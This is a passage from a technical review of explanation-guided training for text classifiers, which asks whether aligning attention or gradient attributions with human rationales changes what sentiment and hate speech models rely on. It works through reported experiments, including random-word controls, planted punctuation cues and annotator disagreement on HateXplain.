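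Joint training on rollout further supports the idea that the loss merely regularizes training. It changed the AUC of every attribution method by less than 2 points, yet average F1 on IMDb rose to 91.9. Guiding attention raised F1 to the same value while raising attention's AUC by 43 points. Neither F1 gain is much larger than its standard error, so the real effect may be close to zero. If there is an effect, it can't depend on how closely the attributions match the rationales. The finding by Herrewijnen and colleagues that losses based on random words often help about as much supports the same idea.

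The gain that earlier work had found on long film reviews with a loss on input x gradient did not reappear either. That work averaged over only three runs. With 15 runs of the same type of model, F1 on Movies was 91.1 with the loss and 91.0 without it.

The comparison between individual classifiers is weaker evidence. Ferreira and colleagues plotted out-of-domain F1 against plausibility for several datasets, metrics and attribution methods and saw no clear relationship. But classifiers trained in the same way differ little in plausibility, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points for DecompX in the unguided group, and in a group of 15, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. F1 on the validation set didn't predict out-of-domain F1 either, which doesn't mean that being good at sentiment classification is useless on new reviews. The plots do show that developers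 can't use plausibility to pick the classifier that will do best out of domain.

### Was the limit too strict?

The strict limit on rollout raised the AUC to 89.1, close to the 89.4 of models that never learned sentiment, while joint training hardly raised it. Ferreira and colleagues measured out-of-domain F1 only at these two extremes, so a moderate increase in reliance on highlighted words might still improve it.

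The sweep over $\lambda$ covers the range in between, but the researchers report only the two losses on SST-2 for those classifiers. The steady rise in cross-entropy is discouraging but not conclusive, because a classifier that gives up a misleading pattern could lose some accuracy on its training source and gain accuracy elsewhere. Testing the same classifiers on Yelp and IMDb would take little extra work and would show whether this happens. Ferreira and colleagues name the right amount of plausibility as an open question.

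More recent work on hate speech uses softer guidance. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) penalises the squared distance between attributions and rationales, and chooses $\lambda$ on validation data to balance this penalty against classification performance. It also rescales the scores in each text so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which lets several highlighted words score close to 1. It reports that explanations matched the rationales better while classification stayed competitive. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* reports that guiding gradients or attention improved F-scores as well as plausibility and faithfulness. These results make it less likely that gradient guidance always reduces accuracy, but they don't show that the gains came from relying on the highlighted words.

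### Were the rationales at fault?

If the rationales leave out words that matter, a classifier that relies only on highlighted words will lose useful information on every dataset. This fits the rollout results well, since F1 fell by a similar amount in and out of domain.

Other experiments suggest that missing highlights can do harm. Kamp and colleagues found that attention guidance on HateXplain mostly gave better results when the rationale included every word that any annotator had highlighted than when it included only the words they had all highlighted. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) altered which regions of digit and skin-lesion images a model was supposed to ignore. Enlarging these regions to cover useful features did the most damage, while shrinking them had little effect on their proposed method. An absolute-error loss gives every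 unhighlighted word a target of zero, so it trains the model to ignore any word the annotator missed, which is the more harmful kind of mistake.

The form of the target may be as much of a problem as the choice of words. Suppose the rationale for "slow start but a superb ending" is the phrase "a superb ending". Each of its three words has a target of 1/3. A model whose rollout scores put everything on "superb" has a total absolute error of 1.33, while one that spreads them evenly over all six words has an error of 1. So the loss is higher for a model that relies on the one decisive word than for one that ignores the rationale. Because the SST-2 rationales come from phrase ratings, many may contain words such as "a".

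A strict limit on this loss therefore requires the model to use all the highlighted words about equally, as well as to rely on them instead of the other words. Herrewijnen and colleagues include a loss that counts only the attention outside the rationale, and it would be zero for the model that relies on "superb". They applied it to attention weights. Applying it to rollout would show whether accuracy falls because the model gives up the unhighlighted words or because it has to use "a" as much as "superb".

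### Difficult optimisation and strong shortcuts

Optimisation problems probably caused much of the damage from gradient guidance, because many of those runs failed. They explain the rollout results less well, because those runs were stable and met the limit. Constrained training is also not harmful in itself, since classifiers trained with a strict limit on last-layer attention kept their F1 on SST-2.

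Ghitu and colleagues argue that the gradient at a single point is a poor training signal, because in a highly nonlinear network it can change sharply when the input changes slightly. They propose to penalise the largest gradient in the neighbourhood of the input:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

Here $m$ is 1 for features the model should ignore and 0 for the others, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\xi$ is a change smaller than $\epsilon$. If the gradient for a misleading word is at most $\delta$ everywhere between two embeddings, swapping one for the other can change the output by at most $\delta$ times the distance between them. A small gradient at the original embedding alone does not guarantee this.

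Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it for text by substituting words. They replace each misleading word in a review, one at a time, with the word from a list of misleading words that gives the largest gradient, then apply the penalty to the altered review.

They tested this on BERT by planting a cue in IMDb reviews. Every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contained one of the two words at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets for the group of reviews on which the classifier did worst.

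| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 50.0 | 0.1 (0.0) |
| Penalty on the gradient at the input | 71.4 | 64.7 (19.7) |
| Penalty on the largest gradient among random substitutions | 78.2 | 74.0 (5.4) |
| Penalty on the largest gradient found by search | 86.8 | 83.0 (12.3) |

Without guidance, the classifier relied almost entirely on the planted words. Even the plain gradient penalty reduced this reliance. The test measures accuracy instead of attributions, so the classifier's behaviour must have changed. Substitutions gave better results, which is consistent with a penalty at a single point leaving some of the dependence in place, but the large standard deviations make the size of the improvement uncertain.

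In the planted-cue experiment, unlike the movie-review experiment, the penalty covered only words known to be misleading and left the model free to use everything else. There was also a severe problem to correct, whereas the ordinary classifiers of Ferreira and colleagues had the same F1 on Yelp as on the SST-2 test set (94.4) and about 91 on IMDb and Movies. The change of source caused so few errors that relying more on the right words could not have improved the results much.

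## Human highlights compared with random words

If an explanation loss helps mainly as a regulariser, it should help about as much when it marks the wrong words. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this on BERT and DeBERTa by training attention towards either human highlights or the same number of random words. On ordinary data, random words often improved accuracy about as much as human highlights did. When the training reviews contained a planted misleading cue, human highlights worked better, but SHAP explanations barely differed between the two kinds of training.

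Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, had run a similar control on models that answer questions about images. In the test set, the common answers to each type of question differed from those in training, so a model that had memorised common answers did badly. The ordinary model scored 40.1 per cent. Training its gradients to rank image regions as people did raised this to 48.2, and using random rankings raised it to 48.1. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0 per cent to 73.9 and 72.0 respectively. A loss that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero worked about as well, so Shrestha and colleagues attributed the gains to regularisation.

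For text, however, the evidence suggested that it matters which words are highlighted. The gain in accuracy had disappeared when Stacey and colleagues shuffled their attention targets within each sentence.

### The random-word control

Herrewijnen and colleagues guided the classification token's attention in the last layer, averaged over heads. Guiding attention rollout or only the three best heads did not significantly change their results. They used four datasets with human highlights:

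| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Average tokens | Highlighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 1,472 | 489 | 33 |
| SST | Sentiment of film review sentences | 6,541 | 22 | 10 |
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 14,102 | 27 | 11 |
| VAST | Stance in newspaper comments | 519 | 128 | 32 |

(This IMDb set is much smaller than the usual one with 50,000 reviews.)

The control for each training text is a random set of tokens, equal in number to the human-highlighted ones and drawn from outside them where possible. On SST, this control is close to the opposite of the human highlights, since it covers most of the words they leave out. The experiments also included an entropy regulariser, which spreads attention evenly over the text.

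They compared absolute error, squared error, KL divergence, order loss and attention mass, which counts only the attention outside the highlighted words. The first three use softmax targets, which are weak on long texts. In a 489-token review with 33 highlights, the target gives the highlighted words only 16 per cent of the attention, and the human and random targets overlap by 90 per cent. With these losses, similar results for human and random highlights on IMDb are therefore less surprising than they look. Attention mass and order loss don't have this problem.

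### Accuracy

The table shows BERT's F1 after training on IMDb reviews. The figures for human and random words are averages over the five losses.

| Training reviews | IMDb: no penalty | IMDb: human | IMDb: random | Yelp: no penalty | Yelp: human | Yelp: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
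| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With 500 reviews, random words produced nearly as much improvement as human highlights on both IMDb and Yelp's business reviews. With the full training set, there was hardly any improvement.

Human highlights may still be slightly better than random words. On the IMDb test set, they had the higher F1 in 14 of the 20 combinations of loss and training size, while random words had the higher F1 in five. But each result averages only three runs, and the test set has 189 reviews, so a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. Stacey and colleagues needed 25 runs to measure a gain of 0.4 points, which is too small to detect in an experiment of this size. The two studies are compatible, because random words can account for the large gains on small training sets and the right words may add a little more.

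Some of the large gains also come from poorly trained baselines. Herrewijnen and colleagues searched automatically for a learning rate in each setting. For BERT without a penalty on 100 SST sentences, the search chose 0.0000001. At that rate, the roughly 35 updates in training would hardly have changed the model. On 500 IMDb reviews, the F1 of the unpenalised classifier had a standard deviation of 0.16, so at least one run probably went badly. Comparing human with random words is safer because the researchers list the same learning rate and $\lambda$ for both.

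The one clear exception was DeBERTa on 500 HateXplain posts. Under four of the five losses, it reached an F1 of 0.69 to 0.71 with human highlights, compared with 0.45 to 0.64 with random words and 0.39 with no penalty. The advantage disappeared with all 14,102 posts. BERT's published in-domain results for HateXplain can't confirm either finding, because they are identical to the SST results.

### Overfitting to shuffled labels

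Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the penalty acts like noise, making it harder for a model to memorise its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a classifier could lower its training loss only by memorising. Without a penalty, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With the penalty, neither model converged during the roughly 150 steps shown, and the curves for human and random words looked similar. They connect this to a 1995 proof that training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, a standard penalty that keeps a model's output smooth.

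The result shows that the penalty can hinder memorisation no matter which words are marked. It is weaker evidence that noise is the reason. In the main experiments on 500 reviews, DeBERTa's learning rate was 0.00002 with the absolute-error penalty and 0.00004 without a penalty. If the shuffled-label test kept these settings, the lower rate alone would have slowed memorisation.

The model can learn to match a target that stays the same for each text, so such a target also isn't noise in the usual sense. The penalty might instead work by pushing the same parameters in a different direction from the classification loss. The entropy regulariser gave about the same accuracy as no penalty, so not every restriction on attention seems to help. Targets that single out different positions in each text might be harder to match, and so interfere more with memorisation.

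### SHAP scores on ordinary data

Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP as a non-guided attribution method. They explained 100 test texts per dataset (21 for VAST, its whole test set) and computed the AUC of the SHAP scores against the human highlights.

SST is the best test because attention changed most there. After training BERT on all the sentences, the AUC of attention was 0.49 without a penalty and 0.74–0.83 with human highlights. The AUC of SHAP fell from 0.64 without a penalty to 0.60–0.62 with human highlights, and to 0.61 or 0.62 with random words. This agrees with what Ferreira and colleagues found with other attribution methods. On the full IMDb set, guidance barely changed attention itself (0.64 without a penalty, 0.63–0.70 with human highlights), so there was little change for SHAP to detect.

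In Herrewijnen and colleagues' figures, the AUCs of attention and SHAP have a rank correlation of 0.7 on IMDb and 0.1 on SST for BERT trained with human highlights, although they write that the two don't correlate. The correlation on IMDb doesn't show that guidance changed the SHAP scores, because both AUCs tended to be higher in models that classified better, which could produce the correlation by itself.

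On HateXplain, SHAP's AUC for DeBERTa trained on all posts rose from 0.57 without a penalty to between 0.68 and 0.75 with a penalty based on human highlights. It rose almost as much, to between 0.65 and 0.74, with random words, which mostly lie outside the highlights. The choice of words therefore can't be the main reason for the increase.

The DeBERTa results for SST and VAST are not usable here. In all 35 comparisons, the reported SHAP AUC is identical to two decimals for human and random words, although the F1 scores often differ. Separately trained models would not match that closely, so one set of figures was probably copied from the other.

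### Punctuation that predicts the label

Herrewijnen and colleagues also planted a punctuation cue in 25, 50 or 75 per cent of 500 IMDb training reviews. They replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark in positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark in negative ones.

They then tested the classifiers on reviews with the same cue, on unmodified reviews, and on reviews with the cue flipped, so that positive reviews had question marks and negative ones had exclamation marks. A classifier that relies on the punctuation should get nearly everything right on the first set and nearly everything wrong on the flipped one. BERT without a penalty did this, with an F1 of 1.00 when the cue was intact and 0.07 or less when it was flipped.

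The next table shows F1 for one loss per model, chosen because human highlights helped most with it.

| Model and training | Flipped: 25% | Flipped: 50% | Flipped: 75% | Unmodified: 25% | Unmodified: 50% | Unmodified: 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no penalty | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| BERT, squared error, human | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BERT, squared error, random | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
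| DeBERTa, no penalty | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error, human | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error, random | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The highlights only partly reduced the models' dependence on punctuation. BERT's F1 of 0.27 means it labelled roughly 27 per cent of the flipped reviews correctly. Guessing would get about half right, so BERT was still following the punctuation most of the time.

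Other losses generally had smaller effects. Across both models, all five losses and all three percentages, human highlights gave a higher F1 than random words on flipped reviews in 16 of 30 comparisons and a lower one in two. In many of the 12 ties, both F1 scores were at or near zero. The advantage also depended on the weight $\lambda$. With the cue in half the training reviews, F1 on flipped reviews rose as $\lambda$ increased, but the rise was clear only with human highlights.

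The results on unmodified reviews are stronger evidence that the choice of words matters. With the cue in 75 per cent of the training reviews, BERT's F1 on these reviews averaged 0.77 over the five losses with human highlights and 0.60 with random words. Without a penalty it was 0.55, close to guessing. The random words never included the planted marks, so avoiding punctuation can't explain the difference. BERT must have learned something from being directed to the highlighted words specifically.

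The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. DeBERTa's 0.37 on flipped reviews has a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs, so its lead over the 0.20 for random words could be due to chance. For BERT with human highlights, the reported standard deviation of F1 is zero everywhere, which is implausible for three different seeds. These results may rest on only one run. DeBERTa's squared-error results are identical for human and random words, which again suggests a copying error.

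### Why SHAP might have missed the change

SHAP's match with the highlights stayed almost the same in these experiments. For BERT with the cue in 25 per cent of reviews, the AUC was 0.58 with human highlights under squared error, 0.56 with random words and 0.59 with no penalty. For DeBERTa at 75 per cent, under absolute error, the AUCs were 0.57, 0.55 and 0.56, respectively.

The classifiers nevertheless gave different labels to the same reviews, so they computed different functions. Either the AUC didn't capture a change in the SHAP scores, or the scores didn't reflect the change in the model. *UNMASK* also relies on evidence from model outputs. It removes a suspected cue from a text while keeping the meaning, and measures how much the model's probability for the associated label falls. It concludes that the model uses the cue only if the average fall is large enough and statistically significant.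 This test doesn't use an attribution method, so an unchanged SHAP score can't invalidate its result.

The effect could easily have been too small to detect in the AUC. Suppose a 489-token review has 33 highlighted tokens and 25 planted marks. If the marks outrank every highlighted word, they lower the AUC by 25/456, or 5.5 points. If training moved them to the middle of the ranking, the AUC would rise by about half that amount. But BERT's F1 on flipped reviews rose by only 20 points, so the ranking may have changed this much in only a fifth of reviews, which would raise the average AUC by about half a point. Reported standard deviations between runs were as high as 4 points. Explaining more than 100 reviews would not have solved this, because the expected change is so small.

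Repetition makes the AUC even less sensitive. If any one exclamation mark is enough to raise the probability of "positive" by 0.5, 25 of them split that increase and each has a Shapley value of 0.02. A highlighted word that adds 0.03 ranks above all of them, although the marks together have a far larger effect. In such a review, the AUC would be high even for a classifier that relies mostly on punctuation.

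The SHAP scores may also be unreliable. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on the same BERT classifier and the same Yelp reviews. With 200 samples per review, the rank correlation between runs was only 0.16, and two runs shared about one of their top five tokens. With 8,000 samples, the correlation rose to 0.63, but each review took about two minutes. The scores were less stable for longer texts.

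Herrewijnen and colleagues used a different estimator, SHAP's partition algorithm, so these figures don't carry over directly. The algorithm divides a text into a hierarchy of token groups and splits the credit at each level. The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. The number of model evaluations needed for an exact answer grows with the square of the text's length, so a 489-token review would need on the order of 240,000. According to *Partition explainer*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, the algorithm often leaves credit on a group instead of dividing it among the tokens when it has fewer evaluations. An exclamation mark after "a superb ending" might then share its credit with the highlighted phrase, which would make it harder to distinguish following the words from following the punctuation.

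Methods that remove words can find a planted cue in long reviews, at least when the cue is a single token. Bastings and colleagues planted one in IMDb reviews, and LIME, using 1,000 altered texts per review, ranked it first in 99 per cent of cases for BERT. They did not test SHAP, and their cue was not repeated throughout the review.

The weakness of the AUC is enough to explain the result, though SHAP may have failed. Adding up the SHAP scores of all the punctuation marks in each review would help to show whether it did. Flipped reviews would be especially informative, because a classifier that relies on punctuation predicts the wrong label for them. The highlighted words should then count against its prediction and get low scores, whereas they should get high scores if the classifier relies on the words.

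### Is the change only on the surface?

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that supervising attention doesn't make a classifier rely more on the highlighted words. The planted punctuation shows that this can't be true in general, because a loss on BERT's last-layer attention changed which labels it gave, and the change depended on which words the loss marked.

The data may explain the difference. On sentiment classifiers trained on ordinary SST-2 and IMDb reviews, *UNMASK* found no surface pattern that the models demonstrably exploited, and training to remove the suspected ones didn't help. If ordinary reviews offer few strong shortcuts, directing a classifier to the right words adds little, and random words may regularise it about as well. When most of the training reviews contain planted punctuation, a classifier can rely on that punctuation and learn little about what the words mean, and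 highlights can supply that information.

Even then, the classifier may not give the words more weight than the cue. With punctuation planted in 75 per cent of reviews, BERT trained on human highlights with squared error had an F1 of 0.83 on unmodified reviews but only 0.01 on flipped ones. It had learned to classify sentiment from the words, but its predictions followed the punctuation almost every time the two conflicted. This can happen with last-layer attention because the hidden states at the highlighted words may already contain information about the punctuation.

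## Hate speech classifiers trained on annotators' highlights

Hateful posts often name a group, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of hate and flag harmless posts about the same people. Training on annotators' highlights might prevent this, and researchers apply explanation losses to hate speech more often than to any other task. Several studies check only the attribution method used in training, which is weak evidence about what the classifier uses.

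### HateXplain

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2021) released about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words behind their label. The researchers averaged the highlights and applied a softmax to make a target for the model's attention. Their explanation loss was the cross-entropy between this target and the attention. For BERT, they used the classification token's attention in the last layer.

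They measured bias with three AUCs. Each is the share of pairs in which a toxic post gets a higher toxicity score than a normal one. In the first, both posts name a group. In the second, only the normal post names one, so the AUC falls if group names cause false alarms. In the third, only the toxic post names one, so the AUC falls if the classifier misses hate against groups. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) lists the results shown in the table. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

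| Measure | Recurrent network | With guided attention | BERT | With guided attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.614 | 0.629 | 0.674 | 0.687 |
| Attention: AUPRC | 0.643 | 0.841 | 0.778 | 0.626 |
| LIME: AUPRC | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.747 | 0.722 |
| Attention: comprehensiveness | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.447 | 0.424 |
| Attention: sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.001 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 0.160 |
| LIME: comprehensiveness | 0.308 | 0.343 | 0.436 | 0.500 |
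| AUC, both posts name a group | 0.653 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| AUC, false alarms | 0.662 | 0.691 | 0.709 | 0.745 |
| AUC, missed hate | 0.668 | 0.674 | 0.757 | 0.763 |

In the recurrent network, training attention on the highlights made it match them much better. LIME attributions also matched them slightly better, although LIME was not used in training. In BERT, the same kind of training made attention match the highlights worse. The weak softmax target may be part of the reason, although it worked in the recurrent network.

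Bias fell in both models. The bias measures depend only on the classifiers' outputs, so this is better evidence of changed behaviour than any of the attention scores. But without a control that used random words, we can't tell whether the highlighted words were responsible. The size of the effect is also uncertain. For posts that name a group, the BERT that Eilertsen and colleagues trained without guidance had an AUC of 0.717, while the other unguided BERT had 0.762, a difference as large as the gain from guidance.

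### Guiding one attention head

Eilertsen and colleagues used annotators' highlights to guide one of BERT's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), in the middle of the network. The target was 1 for each token marked by at least half of the annotators who supplied highlights, and 0 for every other token. They applied a squared-error loss only to offensive and hateful posts.

Raising the weight of this loss from 0 to 100 increased the head's token F1, which measures its overlap with the highlighted tokens, from 0.12 to 0.68. Macro F1 went from 0.671 to 0.694 without a steady trend, and the AUC for posts that name a group stayed between 0.711 and 0.722. Guiding any other head in the same layer worked about equally well. Training can evidently make any chosen head match the highlights, while the other 143 can still collect information from other words.

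On HateXplain, Eilertsen and colleagues examined only the guided attention head, so it is unknown whether guidance would also have changed LIME or gradient scores. They report that their guided classifier detected hate against groups better than Mathew and colleagues' guided BERT (AUC 0.835 against 0.763), but their unguided classifier already scored 0.817. In one example, a hateful post compares refugees to rabid foxes. Guidance moved attention to the words of the comparison and raised the probability of "hate speech" from 7 to 39 per cent, but the classifier still labelled the post "offensive".

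### A loss on harmful texts only

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* compares four guided attributions. The researchers trained RoBERTa on HateXplain and a multilingual RoBERTa on BullySent, which contains 6,436 posts that mix Hindi and English. They merged hate speech and offensive posts into one harmful class. For harmful posts only, they added the KL divergence between the normalised highlights and the normalised attributions to the training loss.

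The next table shows their results when each attribution method selects a fixed number of top words. The drop is how much the classifier's confidence falls when those words are deleted.

| Guided attribution | HateXplain: F1 | Token F1 | Drop | BullySent: F1 | Token F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | – | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
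| Input x gradient | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Accuracy rose from 0.78 to at most 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.84 to at most 0.86 on BullySent. The study's reported gains in plausibility and faithfulness are hard to assess because the first row has no scores for either. For example, attention's token F1 of 0.58 on HateXplain could be a large improvement or no improvement at all.

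Each model also appears to have been scored only with the attribution method that its training guided. The rows therefore differ in both training and attribution method, and integrated gradients may score well on deletion because they are more faithful on any classifier. Scoring the attention-guided model with integrated gradients, and the ordinary model with all four methods, would separate these effects.

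LIME's usual software isn't differentiable, so if the researchers used it unchanged, the LIME loss had no effect on training. In that case, chance would be a plausible explanation for the F1 gains of both the LIME model and the attention-guided one, since they gained the same amount on HateXplain.

Restricting the loss to harmful posts makes sense because normal posts have no highlights. But annotators often highlight group names in hateful posts, so the loss trains the model to rely on those names without penalizing it for relying on them in harmless posts. This could strengthen the shortcut that highlights were supposed to remove. Mathew and colleagues' results on false alarms suggest that this is not inevitable, but the multilingual study did not measure bias.

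### Making gradients larger

Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, guide gradients on Chinese posts without human highlights. They take the passages with the highest gradient-based scores in an ordinary classifier, have the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro correct the boundaries, and use the result as the target. If $g_i$ is the length of the gradient of the label's log-probability at token $i$, part of their loss is

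$$\frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\max(0,\ g_j-g_i+1)$$

where $P$ contains the toxic tokens and $N$ the others. It is zero only if every toxic token's gradient exceeds every other token's by at least 1. Ross and colleagues had avoided enlarging gradients, and the formula shows the difficulty. In a two-class model with score $z$ and confidence $p$, the gradient of the log-probability is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$. At 99 per cent confidence, the gradient of $z$ must have a length of at least 100 to meet the margin. The loss therefore favours a less confident model or a much steeper one.

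The classifiers' macro F1 rose from 82.6 to 83.7 per cent on one Chinese dataset and from 82.8 to 83.6 on another, averaged over three runs. Li and colleagues also added a separate loss based on generated arguments for and against each post's toxicity, so the gradient loss may not have caused the gains. They tried the whole method on two models with 8 billion parameters, far larger than the encoders in most of this research. On both datasets, macro F1 rose by less than a point for Qwen3 and fell by less than a point for Llama 3.1.

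### When annotators highlight different words

All these losses need a single target, but annotators often disagree about which tokens to highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average overlap of 0.35 between two annotators' highlights for the same HateXplain post, measured as the number of tokens marked by both divided by the number marked by at least one.

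One of Mathew and colleagues' examples is a post attacking supporters of immigration. The next table shows its three sets of highlights converted into targets that sum to one. The last column shows the result of applying a softmax to the average, as they did, using the standard setting.

| Words | Annotators | Intersection | Majority | Union | Average | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "immigration", "islamic", "progressives", "globalists" | 3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
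| "illegal", "liberal" | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| "culture", "refugees", "idiot" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The seven other words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Using the intersection of the annotators' highlights trains the model to ignore "illegal", even though two annotators considered it evidence. Using the union gives "idiot" the same target as "immigration", but it mostly worked better than the intersection in Kamp and colleagues' experiments.

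The disagreement over words also reflects a disagreement over the label. The annotator who highlighted "idiot" called the post offensive, while the other two called it hate speech. If the training label is "hate speech" and the target is the union of the highlights, the model learns to treat an ordinary insult as a reason for that label. A soft target keeps the insult's weight low, and soft labels (here one third offensive and two thirds hate speech) preserve the disagreement over the label.

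Muscato and colleagues retrained Eilertsen and colleagues' one-head model with several targets, on HateXplain and on 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments with two expert annotators each. They guided attention and measured only attention:

| Target | English: macro F1 | Token F1 | Compr. | Suff. | Portuguese: macro F1 | Token F1 | Compr. | Suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 | 0.906 | 0.745 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
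| Union | 0.662 | 0.612 | 0.428 | −0.031 | 0.897 | 0.556 | 0.259 | 0.080 |
| Random words | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.380 | −0.010 | 0.904 | 0.535 | 0.268 | 0.073 |
| Average, with soft labels and KL loss | 0.673 | 0.681 | 0.406 | −0.033 | 0.909 | 0.655 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally improve both classification and explanations. In English, the average target gave the best token F1, but in Portuguese the majority target was clearly better on all the explanation scores shown here. The comparison is also uneven, because the majority rows' explanation scores are identical to Eilertsen and colleagues' averages over five seeds, whereas Muscato and colleagues used one fixed seed for their own runs.

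The first two Portuguese rows may have had the same target. With two annotators, a threshold of one half gives the union of their highlights if one vote is enough and the intersection if it isn't. If one vote was enough, the targets were the same, and the gap between 0.745 and 0.556 came from something else. The random-word scores are also too high for words unrelated to the highlights. Without guidance, the head's token F1 on HateXplain was 0.12, and random words from anywhere in a post could hardly have taught it to find human highlights in new posts. The random words probably came from those that annotators had highlighted. If so, this control differs from the one Herrewijnen and colleagues used.

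The choice of target affects the attributions. On the immigration post, the model trained on majority highlights selected only the six majority words and predicted hate speech, while the model trained on averages and soft labels selected all nine and predicted "offensive". Across posts, the words selected by two such models had an overlap of 0.42 in English and 0.51 in Portuguese. Two models trained on the same target with different seeds would probably also select somewhat different words, but Muscato and colleagues did not measure this. They name gradient methods, LIME and SHAP as the next step, so it is unknown whether the choice of target affects attributions from methods other than attention.

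The choice of target also matters when researchers score the attributions. Random attribution scores have an AUPRC about equal to the share of highlighted words. For the immigration post, that is 0.25 if the target is the intersection of the annotators' highlights and 0.56 if it is the union, so plausibility figures from studies with different targets aren't comparable.

### Highlights without a guided attribution

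A model can also learn from highlights without an explanation loss. In masked rationale prediction, BERT sees some of the annotators' highlight labels and learns to predict the rest, then learns to classify. In Eilertsen and colleagues' comparison on HateXplain, this method had the best macro F1 (0.699) and the best AUC on all three bias measures. Its attention, however, matched the highlights slightly less well than ordinary BERT's (an AUPRC of 0.745 against 0.778), so a classifier can be less biased without its attention matching the highlights better.

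Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, also leave attributions out of training. They add two small networks to RoBERTa. One reads each token's final vector and predicts whether annotators highlighted the token. The other, the adversary, reads the classification token's vector and tries to predict which group the post is about. The encoder learns to help the first and defeat the second:

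$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{rat}}-0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$$

$\theta$ denotes the parameters of the encoder and of the networks that predict labels and highlights, $\phi$ denotes those of the adversary, and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error. Integrated gradients and SHAP are non-guided here, so they are more informative than the attention scores in the other studies. Still, the model could identify the highlighted words correctly without using them to predict the label, because the two predictions depend on different vectors.

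| Training | Accuracy | Macro F1 | AUPRC: integrated gradients | AUPRC: SHAP | Group gap: integrated gradients | Group gap: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| With rationale loss | 0.756 | 0.732 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| With adversarial loss | 0.759 | 0.735 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| With both | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

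The group gap is the difference in average AUPRC between the groups with the best and worst match. By these figures, the rationale loss mainly improved the match with highlights and the adversarial loss mainly narrowed the gap.

Other results from Talukdar and colleagues make the first effect doubtful. They report the rationale loss without the adversary a second time, as the starting point of a series with increasing adversarial weight. In this second report, the AUPRC of integrated gradients is 0.55, the same as with labels only, and macro F1 is 0.754 instead of 0.732. The two macro F1 scores for the same setting differ by 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.5 points that both losses together add. All models used a single seed.

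### Unequal explanations for different groups

For ordinary BERT, integrated gradients had an AUPRC of 0.58 on posts about women and 0.47 on posts about refugees. A moderator who relies on highlighted words would therefore get less recognisable explanations for posts about refugees. With both losses, the scores for the different groups ranged only from 0.60 to 0.63.

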